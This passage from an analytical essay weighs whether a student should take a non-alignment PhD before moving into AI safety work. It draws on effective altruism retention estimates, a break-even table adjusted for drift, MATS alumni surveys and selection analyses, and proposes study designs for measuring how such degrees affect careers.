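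*Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* (2021) shows that automatic matching can greatly overstate how many people leave. A year after an online conference, automatic matching against the Centre for Effective Altruism's records found only 70% of the 129 attendees who had said they worked for an organisation in the movement. A manual check of the other 39 found only six who seemed to have left, so 95.3% had stayed. If people kept leaving at that rate, about 21% would be gone after five years.

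The retention rate also depends on how "engaged" is defined. According to a comment on *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention*, more than half of respondents to the movement's survey meet the Centre's definition of an engaged member, but only about 10% work for one of the movement's organisations. Those two groups could have very different retention rates.

Despite these problems, a recurring pattern is that people with closer ties to the movement left less often. One of the 24 speakers at the 2014 retreat dropped out, compared with 20% of the other guests. Todd thinks having friends and colleagues in the movement is probably the best predictor of staying. He guesses that over five years about 10% of the most engaged and socially connected people become less involved or leave. His guess is 20% for people about as engaged as the staff of the movement's organisations, 30% for enthusiasts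 without many such ties, and 40% for people who have pledged to donate but do little else. He says these figures are not especially robust.

The database student would probably be closest to the enthusiasts. But people who make friends in a movement may have been more committed to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. The student's isolation might therefore matter less than Todd's figures imply.

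Timing may also count against the degree. Todd expects perhaps half to three quarters as many people to leave in years five to ten as in the first five. A new graduate would spend those riskier early years in the database laboratory. Someone who had worked in AI safety for several years before starting a PhD would be past most of them.

These estimates are also old. Todd warned in 2020 that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal, and that one might drive people away. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022.

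Commitments fade in other movements as well. *Retention in EA—Part III*, based on one day's research, offers a rough guess that effective altruism retains people slightly better than a church youth programme, vegetarianism or the American civil rights campaign Freedom Summer. Its estimate that 14–26% of vegetarians give up within five years looks far too low, as a commenter noticed. If people stay vegetarian for 3.9 to 7.2 years on average, roughly 14–26% give up each year, and half or more would have done so after five.

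None of these figures measures what happened to Karl. Savoie deliberately didn't count a change of cause as drift, so someone who moved from AI risk to global health counts as having stayed. Karl could build databases for a living, give 10% of his salary to charity and go to every local meeting, and most of these methods would count him as having stayed. They would also count as lost some people who had left the movement but still worked on AI safety. Nobody knows how often people change topic, and it might be much more often than the table suggests.

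### People in direct work drift too

The student who turns down the PhD might drift away too. West (2021), in *Retention in EA*, asked about twenty people, mostly organisers of local groups, why others leave effective altruism. The main reasons they gave were being unable to contribute, poor cultural fit or personal conflict, major life events, and burnout or poor mental health. A graduate who applies for safety jobs for two years and gets none could easily feel unable to contribute.

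Burnout seems common among people who do get into the field. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and people who consider leaving may not leave. The essay also describes a resident who arrived well connected and ready to change their life for AI safety, burned out quickly, and went back towards a conventional career. Living, working and eating with people who talked about AI risk all day had made it harder to stop thinking about work.

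Independent researchers depend on short grants and can drift away because the money runs out. A commenter on the essay compared early careers in AI safety with those in academia, where insecure short-term work drives many people out. In AI companies, a safety researcher can gradually move into improving products, under the same pressures from colleagues and pay as the database student. Some alumni of safety fellowships now work on capabilities or outside alignment.

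### How drift changes the gain a degree needs

If a fraction d of students never return to alignment, the others have to make up for them, so the gain required to break even rises by a factor of 1/(1 − d). This assumes that nobody in direct work drifts away. If drift also reduces the output of direct work by a fraction e, the required gain is instead multiplied by (1 − e)/(1 − d), so only the extra drift among students counts against the degree. The table starts from a required gain of 2.

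| Students who never return | No loss in direct work | 10% lost | 20% lost | 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.22 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 30% | 2.86 | 2.57 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.20 | 2.80 |

Todd guesses that 30% of enthusiasts without close ties drift away, compared with 20% of people as engaged as an organisation's staff. At those rates, the required gain is about 2.3. This is only an illustration, since his groups contain different people, and taking a different job might not make the same person one-third less likely to drift.

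The e in the formula is a share of work, not of people. Someone who leaves a safety job after four years has done four years of safety research, but a database student who drifts in the fourth year has done none. Suppose both paths steadily lose 20% of their people every five years. The required gain is then 2.5, rather than the 2 it would be if the losses cancelled out, because steady drift has the same effect in the model as a shorter half-life. If most people who leave direct work do so within the first year, the losses come much closer to cancelling out.

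Drift can also be temporary. One member of the 2011 team was listed early on as whereabouts unknown, but he later went back to work for the Centre. Suppose 30% of students drift, but a third of those come back five years late. With a five-year half-life, each late returner contributes half as much as someone who returned on time, so the required gain falls from 2.86 to 2.67.

A student doing this calculation should leave out the chance of ending up like Ines, who found something better to do about existential risk. By the student's current goals, that outcome isn't a loss.

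### Safeguards

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of the usual safeguards prevents drift. Students who join a safety reading group may well drift less than those who don't, but they were probably more interested from the start. A fair test would need something like a programme with more applicants than places, which could admit people by lottery and compare them with the rejected applicants five years later. It would also need a lot of students. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* calculates that it takes a sample of 185 people just to detect a fall in yearly retention from 95% to 90%.

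A safeguard can be worth the time even if it doesn't work very well, though. One that reduces drift from 30% to 20% is worthwhile if the time it takes lowers the graduate's productivity in alignment by less than 12.5%.

A safety reading group gives students a regular reason to keep up with the field, and possibly some friends in it. Gleave recommends having one person study a safety researcher's agenda, explain and defend it, and then debate it with the group. This would give the database student practice at judging what matters for safety, which they won't get in the lab. A group only works if a few other people nearby are interested.

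**Visits to a safety hub** put the student among people who treat alignment as normal work. The reasons West heard most often for staying included friends, career benefits, and responsibilities or recognition. A visitor can make some friends in a summer, but responsibilities usually take longer to acquire. Being surrounded by the subject can also drive someone away, as with the resident who burned out at Constellation.

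**An internship** is the most likely of these to lead to a job offer. A student who spends the last summer of the PhD with a safety team may graduate with an offer from that team as well as one from the cloud company. The student also finds out whether they like the work before turning down other offers.

**A public promise** might help, but experience with donations is discouraging. According to *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, the organisation behind the 10% pledge models its members' future giving by assuming that 59.4% record at least one donation in their first year and 27.8% in their fortieth. The later figure is a projection, and some members give without recording it, but clearly not everyone keeps the pledge. Savoie also recommends putting money meant for charity into a fund from which the donor can't take it back, but there is no equivalent for a career.

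**A date for reconsidering**, set before enrolling, is supported by one example, Wehner's. But he was unhappy by the time of his review, which made the review hard to ignore. A database student who has drifted may be enjoying the work when the date comes, and may be judging it by the laboratory's standards. It would help to write down before enrolling what should have happened by the end of the second year, such as a first alignment project or the adviser's agreement to a change of topic, and to ask a friend in AI safety to check whether it has.

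## What records of careers show

None of the retention studies recorded what people had studied. The fullest career records in AI safety come from fellowships, especially MATS, which follows up with its alumni and benefits when they do well. A graduate student in databases who planned to move to alignment but never applied for a fellowship would not appear in these records.

### The 2025 survey of MATS alumni

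In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni where they worked, whether they had published or received funding since the fellowship, and how the fellowship had helped them. It received 123 replies, and the sixth, seventh and eighth rounds were the best represented. MATS doesn't give a response rate, but about 450 people had been through the programme by then, so if it asked them all, roughly 27% replied.

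The results come from a collection of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) produced in May to improve how it chooses fellows. The analyses are unsigned, but they mention work by someone called Sanyu, which is also the name of the person who runs MATS's applications, so they probably came from that team. One technical note ends "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant did part of the work.

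Several summaries in the analyses contradict the tables beside them. According to the summary of the alumni survey, people credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV more often than with new skills. But in the table, better research or technical skills have 32 mentions, a stronger CV has 30, and connections have 24.

The table of jobs is harder to believe. Its rows add up to about 81% of 106 alumni having worked at a frontier AI company and 95% at an AI safety organisation. Yet when MATS advertised its ninth round, it counted only a little over 200 alumni across a list of employers that included frontier AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits. The share who had published since the fellowship, about 64%, is more plausible. But nearly a third of the 106 came from the eighth round, which ran in the same year as the survey, so there had been little time for their careers to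 go well or badly.

MATS warns that enthusiastic and successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey, and treats the results as an upper limit on what the fellowship achieves. A bigger problem for the database student is that the results don't compare alumni who have a PhD with those who don't.

### Whether a PhD helps someone get into MATS

MATS scored its summer 2026 applicants for experimental research with a formula that had no separate term for degrees. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant.

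The database student might finish the PhD and earn 8 out of 10 for research skills. If MATS treats databases as a distant field, the 8 becomes 4.8, slightly below the score of an applicant with directly relevant experience who earned a 5. If it treats databases as adjacent, the 8 becomes 6.8. The discount is MATS's guess about how well research skills carry over, and nobody has checked it against how fellows from distant fields do afterwards.

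Applicants' success also varied with the type of referee they had. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation got onto at least one mentor's shortlist, compared with 7.2% of those without one. For referees in academic AI or machine learning, the figures were 11.3% with and 7.1% without, and for those in another science or engineering subject, 9.7% with and 8.3% without. The letters don't explain the whole difference, because an applicant with a referee in AI safety has usually done some work there already. But the difference is what one would expect if praise from a database professor, for example, counts for less than praise from someone in AI safety.

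Plenty of people with doctorates, or at least on the way to one, apply. This is how education varied across five rounds, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Round | Doctorate | Master's | Bachelor's | No college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% |
| 7th | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% |
| 8th | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% |
| 9th | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% |
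| 10th (summer 2026) | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% |

The doctoral share rose for four rounds and then fell sharply, though the accompanying text describes it as shrinking modestly. The last row adds up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing from it, and the drop may come from a change in the form.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* in January 2026 that about 15% of fellows had finished a PhD and 20% had no bachelor's degree. The 15% probably can't be compared with the 28% of ninth-round applicants listed under PhD, because the application form seems to record the degree a person is working on. If a fifth of fellows are undergraduates, most undergraduate applicants must be listed under bachelor's degrees, and many of the 28% would likewise be current PhD students. Comparing the two figures directly would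 make people with doctorates seem a little under half as likely to get in as everyone else.

Kidd said that fellows who arrive with research experience do "so much better on average", and that staying in academia to get a PhD is a strong option for many people. His impression is some evidence, since he has watched several hundred fellows, but he didn't say what field the PhD should be in.

### Whether it helps once they are there

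MATS also checked what in fellows' applications had predicted their mentors' ratings of their subject knowledge, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the items tested, including level of education, together accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in the seventh round, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. (The summary mistakenly gives the figure as less than 25% in every round.) Each round's calculation included between 55 and 67 fellows. No item, education included, was a strong predictor in all three rounds.

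A PhD may be useful even if MATS fellows with and without one do equally well, because comparing only fellows misses whatever helped them get in. Suppose 40% of applicants with a PhD are good enough for the fellowship, compared with 20% of those without one, and MATS admits exactly the people who are good enough. The two groups of fellows would then do equally well, even though the applicants with PhDs were twice as likely to qualify.

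The same problem affects other selective programmes. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research. None of the information they had about applicants predicted how students did in the programme, how much research they did later or where they chose to work. Even a comparison of the top and bottom fifths of students found no predictors.

Past papers were a somewhat better guide to later papers. For *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, MATS built a formula from fellows' applications. One way to read the statistic the paper reports is that, given one fellow who had published since the fellowship and one who hadn't, the formula picked the right one between 72% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would do worse on new people, because MATS tested it on the same small groups it had used to build it.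 An applicant's earlier publication record was the strongest single predictor in the two rounds that scored it.

A PhD may help because it usually produces papers. But an applicant with two papers from a year as a research assistant also has a publication record. MATS didn't test whether papers in distant fields predict alignment papers as well as papers in closely related fields do.

### Where fellows went

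One participant in a summer research project looked up the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI. This avoids the problem that some alumni don't answer surveys. Only 12.4% had done another AI safety fellowship first, so most came from outside the usual sequence of programmes. Afterwards, 11.1% did another one.

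The share still working in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure of 80%. A reader found this surprisingly high and asked what counted as AI safety. The author had used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye whether each person counted, without a formal definition, and described the results as a rough guide.

Another reader asked how many fellows now work for frontier AI companies, which he saw as creating the risk, and how many work on capabilities. The author estimated 4.5%, or about 30 people, but excluded anyone explicitly on a safety team at those companies. Someone who thinks safety teams mainly help their companies release products sooner would want to count them. The reader also pointed out that none of this shows what the fellows would have done otherwise.

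Thirty-six fellows stayed for MATS's extension between April and July 2024. MATS followed up with them about five months later, but only 18 answered. Six of those 18 were doing independent research, four were in a PhD and three had no job.

Most of the fellows had wanted a job at an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier company and did so, although one person took a technical job outside safety at such a company. Two people whose first choice was academia started or returned to a PhD. For these fellows, a PhD therefore often came after a safety fellowship or ran alongside it. MATS doesn't give the subjects of the theses.

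The three without jobs had completed two stages of a highly selective programme five months earlier, so a student who turns down a PhD cannot count on moving straight into direct work. MATS attributed their unemployment to a lack of backup plans, difficulty moving from supervised research to industry, and gaps in technical skill or research experience.

MATS had a better response to an earlier survey, in 2024, answered by 72 people, or 46% of alumni from the first four rounds. A fifth had a PhD, 40% had stopped at a master's and 40% at a bachelor's. When surveyed, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research on their own.

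That makes 78% in alignment, but about 85 people didn't reply. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those people worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey alone can't rule out that most people had left.

Only one respondent (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". Two others who answered later also chose it, and MATS lists what all three were doing. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Another combined alignment and pretraining there. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Only the first job looks plainly like capabilities work, so even people classifying their own jobs didn't agree on what belongs in that category.

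Some of the most relevant answers came from people in universities:

- One was a postdoc on topics outside alignment who still thought about alignment research in their spare time. This is the outcome the database student should worry about, and nothing in the survey indicates how common it is.
- Another had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a thesis project.
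- A third was about to pause a PhD to join an alignment team at Anthropic.
- A student who took time away for MATS reported that it had slightly affected the relationship with their supervisor, because the work had nothing to do with the PhD.
- One had interested more people at their university in alignment, and their adviser was going to teach a course on safety.

The last case is a small piece of evidence that students can bring professors into the field, but the survey doesn't show how many students tried.

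### Degrees in the field

Nobody seems to have surveyed working AI safety researchers about their degrees and subjects. The available figures describe fellows, who are mostly early in their careers. In the winter of 2023–24, 10% of the 63 people at MATS had a PhD and 48% were still studying for a degree. An informal count on a forum found that only one in eight research staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had started a PhD. The count was posted in reply to a description of another group in which almost everyone had started one.

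MATS publishes short biographies of its staff, including 28 research managers, who help fellows plan projects and develop as researchers. By a rough count, at least 11 of the 28 have finished a doctorate, five in AI or computer science and six in other fields, such as nanotechnology, pharmaceutical sciences and neuroscience. None of the 11 theses was plainly about alignment.

People with non-alignment degrees find work in AI safety, but many came after long careers elsewhere; one neuroscientist had spent 12 years at Google. Research managers also support other people's research more than they lead their own, so a count of them is weak evidence about whether such degrees produce research leads.

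### Six careers at MATS

The same staff page covers most of the routes open to the database student.

| Person | Education | Before MATS | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Kidd | PhD in physics | Independent alignment research | Chief executive |
| Nate | PhD in the cognitive neuroscience of language, emotion and schizophrenia | Data scientist at medical start-ups | Interim scientific director |
| Eleni | PhD research on safety-relevant properties of language models | Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI | Research manager |
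| Laura | Studied physics; no graduate degree listed | Co-founded a biotechnology start-up, then software engineering | Head of research |
| Juan | Bachelor's in mathematics with computer science | Organised AI safety and effective altruism groups in Boston | Head of the programme team |
| Rich | Master's in physics; left a physics PhD | Software engineer | Research manager |

Kidd and Rich both seem to have started a physics PhD in 2017. Rich discovered AI safety four months in and left early the next year to become a software engineer. He didn't begin moving into AI safety until 2024, and then joined MATS, first as a fellow and later as an employee. If he had stayed in the PhD, he would probably have finished it by the time he began that move.

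Kidd did finish his physics PhD, in 2023, but he was already working in AI safety by then. He had spent three years organising an effective altruism group at his university, taken part in MATS's pilot round and, from mid-2022, shaped its strategy. Like Critch's, his career supports the claim that a PhD leaves time for other things, but it doesn't show that the physics was useful.

Two people's careers can't show that staying in a PhD is better. Rich may have needed those years as an engineer for other reasons, and he wrote software while Kidd wrote a thesis, so both were building career capital outside alignment. But their careers do show that someone can leave a PhD without going straight into direct work.

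Laura and Juan reached senior posts, and their pages list no graduate degree. Eleni's research was already about the safety of language models. Backgrounds vary as much among people known for the research itself. Chris Olah has no degree, and Jack Lindsey has a doctorate in computational neuroscience. A reader could find an example of any path, which is a reason not to give any one example much weight.

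### Why success stories mislead

Examples like these include only people who succeeded. To estimate the chance of success on each path, the database student also needs to know how many people tried it. Suppose a survey of research leads finds 20 with doctorates outside alignment and 10 without graduate degrees. If 400 people took such a doctorate hoping to become a lead, and only 50 tried without a graduate degree, then 5% of the first group succeeded and 20% of the second, even though the survey found twice as many leads with doctorates. These numbers are invented, and the real success rates could favor the doctorate.

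The people missing from the first group are mostly those who never came back, such as the student who took a job at a cloud company, and no fellowship has a record of them. People who tried direct work and gave up are also missing, though some of them applied somewhere and left a record.

MATS also chooses people who were already likely to do well. It made offers to 5.7% of its summer 2026 applicants. Kidd says the programme focuses more on speeding up people already heading into the field than on converting newcomers, because producing a researcher takes a long time and many drop out. If most fellows were heading for AI safety anyway, a high share still working in it a few years later partly reflects who got in.

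Career records also reflect when today's leads trained. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. MATS didn't run its pilot until the winter of 2021–22. Before that, someone who wanted several months of supervised research usually had to find it at a university, so a lead who trained in 2016 may have a doctorate because there were few alternatives.

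The field's small size may also have made it easier to rise without a degree. A talented newcomer could get to know a large part of the field in a few months, and had few competitors for any given job. It isn't obvious which of these effects was larger. Either way, a student who graduates in 2033 will enter a different job market from the one today's leads entered.

### A study that would do better

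Assigning places by lottery would be the cleanest test of how a degree affects careers, but few students would let a lottery decide how they spend six years. A more realistic design compares applicants who were narrowly admitted to a programme with those who were narrowly rejected. The two groups are usually much alike, so if their careers later differ, admission is a likely cause.

MATS already has most of what it would need to study its own fellowship this way. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, 804 reached mentor review, and 189 appeared on at least one mentor's list. Of those 189, 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list.

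Comparing people on either side of the score that sent applicants on to the mentors would mostly compare one group of rejected applicants with another, because those just above that line hardly ever got in. In MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way for experimental research made a mentor's list. MATS also let some people through by other routes, including a group of 118 with low scores, 11% of whom did make a list.

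A better study would compare, for each mentor, the lowest-ranked people who got offers with the highest-ranked people on the waiting list. Each round supplies few such people. If 80% of the admitted group and 60% of the others worked on AI safety five years later, the study would need about 80 people in each group, or at least two rounds, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If the second figure were 70%, it would need nearly 300 in each group, or about five rounds. It would need more rounds if it used only the people closest to the line between an offer and the waiting list.

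Some applicants just below the cutoff would also get in later. MATS suggests in *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* that people who came close are more likely to apply again. The researchers would have to keep these people in the rejected group and account for some of them later becoming fellows. If they moved them to the accepted group, the rejected group would lose many of its most persistent members.

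Even a well-run study of this kind would measure only the effect of a fellowship. To learn about the database PhD, researchers would need equivalent records from university departments, where they could use an admissions committee's waiting list as the cutoff. But most people on those lists have no interest in AI risk, and many who are rejected by one department start a similar PhD at another. The results would also apply best to students who barely got in. A student whom every department wanted might gain more from the degree or need it less.

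A simpler study could ask everyone who applies to a fellowship, when they apply, which offers they hold and what they hope to be doing in ten years, then follow their careers. Some would hold both a funded PhD offer outside alignment and an offer of direct work. Comparing those who chose the PhD with those who didn't would remove much of the difference in ability, though not the difference in motives. The researchers should look people up later instead of relying on them to reply, and record the year anyone doing a PhD turned to alignment. They should also have people who don't know each person's education judge the work, because a job title at a safety organisation doesn't show whether someone leads research or how good the research is.

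The results would come some years after 2033, too late for the database student, but old records could give a first estimate within months of how people with non-alignment degrees fare once they try to return. Going by the table of applicants, MATS received about 1,200 applications in its sixth to ninth rounds from people who had a doctorate or were probably working on one. It could look up these applicants' thesis subjects and where they are now, including those it rejected. This would still miss everyone who drifted away before applying.
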